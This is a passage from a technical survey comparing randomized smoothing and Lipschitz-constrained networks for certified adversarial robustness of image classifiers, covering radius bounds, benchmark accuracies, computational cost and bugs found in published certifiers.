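The improvement is too large for the theorem to explain. If the last two rows describe the same smoothed classifier, as the text implies, the new bound multiplies every radius by 1.27. An image certified at 0.25 under the new bound would then have a radius of at least 0.197 under the old one. Accuracy at 0.25 in the last row therefore could not exceed 32.0%, the accuracy of smoothing alone at 0.19, but the reported figure is 39.1%. Something other than the Lipschitz bound must account for at least seven points of accuracy.

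All these radii use the raw probability scale. The heat equation gave a similar improvement on the probit scale, but that argument assumed Φ⁻¹(f) is Lipschitz. A ramp violates this assumption because it reaches 0 and 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite.

### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion classifier has some smoothing built in, and a Lipschitz bound follows without any assumption on its network. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, a later version of the paper whose constant the optimisation section corrected, derive this bound as follows. The score of each class is minus a weighted average of the denoising network's squared reconstruction errors at T noise levels σ_t. Expanding the square gives the squared length of x, the squared length of the reconstruction, and a product of the two images. The terms that involve the network are averages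 over Gaussian noise, so Stein's formula limits how fast they change. Converting the scores into probabilities gives the Lipschitz constant

(1/(2√2))·(√(2/π) + 2/√D)·(1/T)·Σ w_t/σ_t,

where D is the number of pixel values and w_t is the weight of noise level t.

This constant hardly depends on D, but it applies to the raw probability, so the radius is limited. Chen and colleagues calculate that the radius cannot exceed 0.39 and find an average of 0.156. With the corrected constant, these figures would be about 0.75 and 0.30. The bound's smoothness comes entirely from noise, as in the last column of the ramp comparison for large L. Combining the bound with a Lipschitz constant for the denoising network might lower it further, but only if that constant were small.

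They get much larger radii by returning to the probit scale. They redesign the diffusion classifier so that it can classify noisy images, use it as the base classifier and apply the ordinary radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy reaches 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. But each image requires 100 million network evaluations, one for every combination of 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 denoising steps and 10 classes.

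### Soft votes and the variance of sampling

A smooth base classifier can also help without any change to the Lipschitz bound, by making the sampling more precise. Delattre and colleagues use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which states that for a differentiable function h,

Var[h(x + δ)] ≤ σ²·E[‖∇h(x + δ)‖²].

If h is L-Lipschitz, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25. For L = 1, the bound is a quarter of that maximum (0.0625) when σ = 0.25, but it equals the maximum when σ = 0.5 and so adds no information.

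Hard votes discard this smoothness. A network might give two classes scores very close to one half on every noisy copy, so that the scores hardly vary, but counting only the winner turns them into coin flips with maximum variance. The alternative is to average the scores themselves. Softmax, the usual conversion of raw class scores into probabilities, varies smoothly but shrinks the lead of the top class. Sparsemax returns the list of probabilities closest to the raw scores, which often gives several classes exactly zero and preserves larger leads. Dividing the raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, moves either conversion towards hard votes.

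The Clopper-Pearson limit works only for yes-or-no votes. For soft votes, the researchers use the empirical Bernstein inequality, in which the sample variance S of n scores determines the width of the limit. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

and the same holds in the other direction. For 100,000 samples, α = 0.001 and S = 0.01, the limit is 0.0014. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives 0.0059. When every copy gives A a score of 1, the Bernstein limit certifies 3.57σ, slightly less than the 3.81σ from Clopper-Pearson.

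The larger effect of soft votes is on the average itself. Suppose there are two classes, and A scores 0.9 on 70% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest. Hard votes give p_A = 0.7 and a radius of 0.52σ. Soft votes give an average score of 0.765 and a radius of 0.72σ, because A lost the remaining votes only narrowly. But if A scores 0.8 on every copy, hard votes certify a radius of up to 3.81σ, while soft votes certify only 0.84σ.

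The best conversion varies by image, so Delattre and colleagues choose one for each. They use a first set of noisy copies to calculate the radius for softmax, sparsemax and hard votes at 50 temperatures, and select the combination with the largest radius. They then certify with new samples and the ordinary 1/σ bound, without using the ramp formula at either step.

They apply the procedure to a base classifier by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. The table gives the percentage certified accuracy at each radius for the best of three noise levels, using 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

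| Data and radius | Hard votes | Conversion chosen per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 25.5 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

Gains of up to about three percentage points require almost no extra computation, since the network runs on the same number of copies. Part of the gain may come from the radius formula, because the new procedure estimates p_B while the baseline uses 1 − p_A.

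Choosing the conversion separately for each image also weakens the guarantee, for the same reason as choosing σ per image. Suppose hard votes favour class A and softmax averages favour class B, with equal positive radii. A tiny change to the image can then switch the selected conversion and therefore the prediction. The reported certificates hold only if the system keeps the conversion it selected for the original image.

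### Local smoothness and the gap to attacks

The ramp gives a certificate on any scale, because the same ramp remains the worst case as the input moves along it. The ramp is positioned so that its smoothed score at x equals p_A. With two classes, the certified radius is then the distance from x to the ramp's centre, where the smoothed score is one half.

With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, this radius is 1.50σ for p_A = 0.9, compared with the ordinary 1.28σ. The gain is 18% at p_A = 0.6, 17% at 0.9 and 16% at 0.99, and it disappears as p_A approaches 1. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* derives the slope of this ramp with methods from optimal control, then divides the probit value by the steepest slope it can have near x. Using the slope limit at x gives 1.48σ instead of 1.50σ, because the limit falls slightly toward the boundary.

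L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a proven upper bound, but it is often too loose to be useful. The paper compares this product with local constants, estimated by searching for the steepest change within 0.15 of an image.

| Network | Noise in training | Local estimate | Product of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
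| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, while ResNet-110 is an ordinary network. Training with noise makes both much smoother near real images, but the product of the Lipschitz constants of ResNet-110's layers doesn't show this.

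The researchers tested whether smoothness explains why networks resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee. They smoothed the LiResNet trained with noise of 0.5, using σ = 0.12, and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then plotted its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy with both the ordinary radius and the adjusted one. The adjusted curve lies closer to the accuracy under attack. The researchers acknowledge that a direct attack on the smoothed classifier, or a stronger attack, would be a better test.

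However, the adjusted curve does not show certified accuracy. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the local constants, but the search for the steepest change can miss a steeper one, so it only estimates them from below. The paper says that these estimates cannot certify anything and presents the curve as an explanation of the gap.

The theorem assumes that the base classifier is L-Lipschitz everywhere, so even a constant proven within distance 0.15 of the image would not be enough. At σ = 0.12, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 6.7, so almost every noisy copy lands far outside the region where the researchers measured the slope. For the LiResNet in this experiment, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants does hold everywhere. Using L = 6 instead of a local estimate would certify radii about 8% larger than the ordinary ones. For ResNet-110, the product is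 so large that the gain is practically zero.

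## Comparisons with networks built to be Lipschitz

For an ordinary network such as ResNet-110, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is too large to give a useful certificate. A Lipschitz network is built to keep this product small, so applying the margin lemma to its class scores gives a useful certificate without added noise.

### The two certificates

Let F(x) be a network's vector of class scores, and suppose that the whole vector is L-Lipschitz. If the margin at x is M, the theorem given by Brau and colleagues certifies a radius of

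M / (√2·L).

The radius for a smoothed classifier is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the margin between two probit values divided by 2/σ. The formula for a Lipschitz network has √2 in place of the 2 because, as explained in the optimisation section, L limits how fast the whole output vector can change, while 1/σ limits how fast each probit value can change separately.

The lead of class A over class B is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the lead shrinks at a rate of at most √2·L. It shrinks that fast when A's score falls and B's rises at L/√2 each.

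The two rules agree for two classes. If A has probit value s, B has −s, because p_B = 1 − p_A. The vector (s, −s) changes √2 times as fast as s does, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √2/σ. The margin is 2s, and the rule for vectors gives

2s / (√2·√2/σ) = σs,

which is also the smoothing radius. With c classes, the separate limits only imply that the vector of probit values is √c/σ-Lipschitz. For ten classes, putting that constant into the rule for vectors would make the radius 2.24 times smaller than R. Brau and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the difference between two probit values directly.

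Lipschitz networks can benefit from the same idea. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. They multiply the constants of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. If these vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their difference has length 1, while √2 times the norm of the matrix with these two rows is 1.73, so the pairwise rule certifies a radius 73% larger.

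A limit on the whole output vector is more useful when a network makes many predictions at once. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, first calculate a radius Rᵢ for each pixel from its margin. Changing several pixels' predictions requires changes in separate parts of the output vector, and the squared lengths of these changes add up. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change only a set of pixels with

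ΣRᵢ² ≤ ε².

They bound the damage by sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many fit into this budget, starting with the smallest. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 1 can change at most 100 of them. A separate limit for each pixel would not rule out that the perturbation changes them all.

### Building a network with a known constant

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU units are 1-Lipschitz. Each layer can amplify a change in its input by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the product of these constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

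The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, yet the product of their norms is 4. Orthogonal matrices avoid this overestimate because they preserve the length of every vector, so any number of them applied in a row has norm 1.

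Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers:

- A penalty during training pushes WᵀW towards the identity matrix. This usually leaves W only close to orthogonal.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or at least one with norm no greater than 1. The exponential of θ − θᵀ, for example, is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- The training algorithm starts from an orthogonal matrix and makes only updates that keep it orthogonal.

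*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last method for networks with up to two billion parameters. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when transposed. This matrix is small, so the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, the algorithm replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

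LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which normally combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts. It moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Its nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some channels. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, whereas a ReLU erases differences between negative inputs.

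Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around the image's edges. They claim that such a convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof relies on an equality they do not establish, and the theorem is false for large kernels. On a 4-by-4 image, for example, some 4-by-4 kernels whose entries are all 1/4 or −1/4 also preserve lengths. The theorem does hold for kernels at most half as wide as the image. LipNeXt's certificates do not depend on the theorem, since they only require that shifts preserve lengths, which they do.

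A small Lipschitz constant doesn't give useful radii unless the margins are large. One remedy is to train with the hinge loss

max(0, √2·L·ε − M),

where M is the lead of the correct class. The loss is zero only when the network certifies the correct class at radius ε. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead introduces an extra "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The predicted class beats it exactly when the certified radius exceeds ε, so ordinary classification training also increases the radii. For the photograph on which an ordinary network lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, Brau and colleagues show a 1-Lipschitz network that certifies a radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

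Standard attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token by a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of tokens. If two tokens are the numbers t and 0, and all the layer's learned weights are 1, the output for the second token changes at a rate of t²/4 + 1/2 as that token moves away from 0. This rate is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. Researchers have designed attention layers with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

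Smoothing avoids this difficulty because its Lipschitz constant comes from the noise. The smoothed classifiers that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses as baselines could be built without calculating spectral norms, even though they contain standard transformers with 87 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 305 million for ImageNet.

### What each can represent

For every smoothed classifier with two classes, σ times the probit value of A is a 1-Lipschitz score with the same certificates. The converse is false because a smoothed probability is real-analytic, as shown earlier using the heat equation, and so is its probit value wherever that value is finite. A 1-Lipschitz function with a kink therefore cannot be σ times the probit value of any smoothed classifier.

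The signed distance to a decision boundary is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on A's side and negative on B's. It often has kinks. For a ball of radius r centred at the origin, it is r − ‖x‖, which has a kink at the centre. LipNeXt's final pooling layer already computes norms of this kind. A network whose score is the signed distance certifies the true distance at every input. At the centre of the 3,072-dimensional ball discussed earlier, smoothing with 100,000 samples certified at most about 6.6% of the true distance.

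The certified radius is smaller than the true radius for nearly all other shapes too. For the two to be equal at even one input, the probit value would have to fall at the full rate of 1/σ all the way to the boundary. By the equality case of the heat-equation proof, this happens only for half-spaces. For any other two-class base classifier, a finite true radius is strictly larger than the certified one, even with exact probabilities, although the difference may be tiny.

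It is less clear which 1-Lipschitz functions real networks can learn. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU units can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. The general case with several outputs is open. For two classes, a large enough Lipschitz network could therefore approximate any smoothed classifier's score on that region as closely as desired. But the network may need to be enormous, because the score comes from an integral over thousands of dimensions. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes part of the lower accuracy of Lipschitz networks to limited capacity. Adding layers or width helps an ordinary network fit its data, but a tight limit on the Lipschitz constant restricts what the added layers can do.

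### Certified accuracy at equal radii

Researchers usually test Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, and smoothed classifiers at multiples of 0.25. A certificate at a larger radius also covers every smaller one, so certified accuracy at 0.5 is a lower bound on certified accuracy at 0.42. The table uses such lower bounds for smoothed classifiers and gives all accuracies in per cent.

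| CIFAR-10 classifier | Runs per image | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, no extra images | 1 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 1 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Smoothing, trained on attacks and noise | 100,000 | at least 73 | at least 58 | at least 58 |
| Smoothing after denoising, σ = 0.25 | 10,000 | at least 57.0 | at least 57.0 | at least 57.0 |
| Smoothing of a diffusion classifier | 100 million | at least 82.2 | at least 70.7 | at least 70.7 |

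The LipNeXt networks have 256 and 512 million parameters. The smoothed classifiers trained on attacks come from Salman and colleagues (2019), who chose the best network at each radius. The diffusion classifier comes from Chen and colleagues.

LipNeXt without extra images and the 2019 smoothed networks, which also used no additional data, are about level at the smallest radius, but the smoothed networks lead by at least 14 points at 0.42. The smoothed diffusion classifier beats even the larger LipNeXt at all three radii, though only narrowly at 0.14, and it needs an enormous amount of computation. Smoothing after denoising needs far less computation and is about level with the larger LipNeXt at 0.42. It relies on an off-the-shelf vision transformer, and developers normally pretrain such models on large image collections.

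Among Lipschitz networks, extra data matters more than the choice of architecture. BRONet, a 2025 network with 68 million parameters, reaches 42.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.42 without generated images and 54.5% with them. LipNeXt, with more than seven times as many parameters, adds only 1.3 points to the higher figure. The loss function matters too. AOL, an older Lipschitz network, beats the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 0.42, with 49.0%, but classifies only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%.

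On ImageNet, smoothing performs far better. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The smoothed classifier is the same at every radius. It combines a denoising network and a transformer, with 857 million parameters in total.

| ImageNet classifier | Unperturbed images | 0.14 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |
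| LipNeXt trained for radius 1.0 | 41.0 | not reported | 22.4 |
| Smoothing after denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | at least 64.4 | 52.4 |

The smoothing figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. False certificates should therefore account for at most about 0.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images. The standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, much less than the 30-point gap at radius 1.0.

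Extra data explains some of this gap, since LipNeXt used none on ImageNet. At radius 0.14, adding generated images raised BRONet from 37.6% to 40.7%. But at radius 1.0, Lin and colleagues report 34.6% for an ordinary smoothed network trained with noise, still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that LipNeXt keeps improving with size. Doubling it from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.1% to 22.4%. At 1.3 points per doubling, reaching 52.4% would take about 23 more doublings. In their experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, greater width continued to help, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not. Increasing size alone would therefore not close the gap to smoothing, though the results are a substantial advance for Lipschitz networks, whose previous best at radius 1.0 in the comparison was 14.2%.

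### Cost and certainty

A Lipschitz network needs one run to classify an image and certify the result. Its Lipschitz constant is the same for all inputs, so the certifier only has to divide the margin by it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that standard smoothing takes about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe Lipschitz methods as up to an order of magnitude faster than smoothing, but the difference is larger when one run replaces thousands.

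In segmentation, the difference in speed determines whether certification can run in real time. The Lipschitz network of Massena and colleagues certifies a 1024 by 1024 pixel street scene in less than 0.1 seconds, and they measured it as about 600 times faster than smoothing methods with comparable certificates. A smoothing method that also accounts for which parts of the image affect each pixel needed 1,204 seconds and 153,600 noisy copies per image.

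The constraints on a Lipschitz network's weights used to make training slow. With its simpler updates, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. But smoothing can reuse an already trained network, whereas a Lipschitz network usually has to be trained specially.

A smoothing certificate also has some chance of being wrong because of unlucky samples, while a Lipschitz certificate has none if the constant and the arithmetic are correct. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* argues that safety-critical systems may be unable to accept this risk, and that a test set with thousands of images should be expected to contain some false certificates. At the usual failure probability, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average.

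Smoothing can make the failure probability very small, though not zero, without the significantly larger number of noisy copies that Hu and colleagues say are needed to reduce it. For most images, the certified radius shrinks only slightly. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to class A. Reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. When all votes go to A, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

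Neither certificate shows whether someone has already tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can also have a large certified radius. They also warn that publishing the radius helps attackers, who then know not to search inside it.

If the attacker's perturbations are known to be shorter than ε, however, a defender can use small margins to detect attacks, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). When an attack changes the prediction, the altered image is within ε of the original, which has a different prediction, so the altered image's margin is at most √2·L·ε. Rejecting every input with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack. This is the same rule as abstaining when the certified radius is at most ε.

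The detector also rejects clean images near a boundary. For an ordinary network, the proven bound on L is too large to be useful, so the rule needs an estimate of L. With an estimate, Zhang and colleagues' detectors rejected every attack tried on one CIFAR-10 network, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a formal certificate. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%.

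### Errors in the Lipschitz constant

If L is too small, a certificate that divides by L is too large. Many implementations estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. The spectral norm is the most W can stretch any vector, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

Suppose W doubles one direction and leaves 99 others unchanged, so its norm is 2. Starting from a vector with equal components in all 100 directions, power iteration estimates the norm as 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98 after one, two and three rounds. Stopping after two rounds makes the certified radius 12% too large. Gram iteration works with the whole matrix and approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly squares WᵀW, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and undoes the powers with a further root. For the same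 W, it gives 3.27 before any squaring, 2.08 after one and 2.0002 after two. Stopping early then gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

Tobler and colleagues found more serious errors in the published certifier for GloRo networks, which were introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. A bug made it compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the last layer. These changes roughly cancel, so the network's behaviour and true constant stay almost the same. The certifier still reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of them.

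Another bug made the program certify an input as robust at every radius whenever all classes had equal scores. Such an input is exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent, and the researchers did so for networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. The remaining flaw was that floating-point arithmetic rounded the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights to zero.

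Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. The replacement calculates upper bounds on the norms once, using exact fractions, and reuses them for every input. The proof covers the certifier for fully connected ReLU networks, but it does not cover some rounding problems. Nor does it apply to LipNeXt, which trains in a number format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's constant therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout the system. For example, if rounding increased the norm of each of 32 layers by 0.1%, the product of the norms would grow by 3.3%.

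Smoothing code can also contain bugs, but a malicious supplier cannot exploit it by manipulating weights in this way, because the 1/σ bound holds for every base classifier, including one designed to deceive the certifier.

### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine smoothing with Lipschitz networks is to smooth a Lipschitz base network, which gives the smaller constants calculated in the previous section. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) proposes HyCAS, a more complicated design. HyCAS connects a 2-Lipschitz network to branches with random filters and random noise in the attention weights, and is trained on images with Gaussian noise. If every random draw gives a 2-Lipschitz network, the average of their scores is also 2-Lipschitz, so the margin certificate still applies to it. But the average has to be estimated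 by sampling, so the result lacks the certainty of an ordinary Lipschitz certificate.

Using a Lipschitz network first, and smoothing only when the network's radius is too small, would save most of the computation on easy images, but it does not automatically preserve either certificate. A small perturbation could reduce the network's margin and switch the system to the smoothed classifier, which may return a different class. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* suggests a valid alternative for future work, in which a smoothed classifier chooses which certified network handles the image, just as it chooses the noise level in the original method. The certified radius is again the smaller of the radii for the choice and for the prediction. The choice still requires thousands of noisy copies of the image, so this design is more flexible but loses the speed of running a Lipschitz network once.
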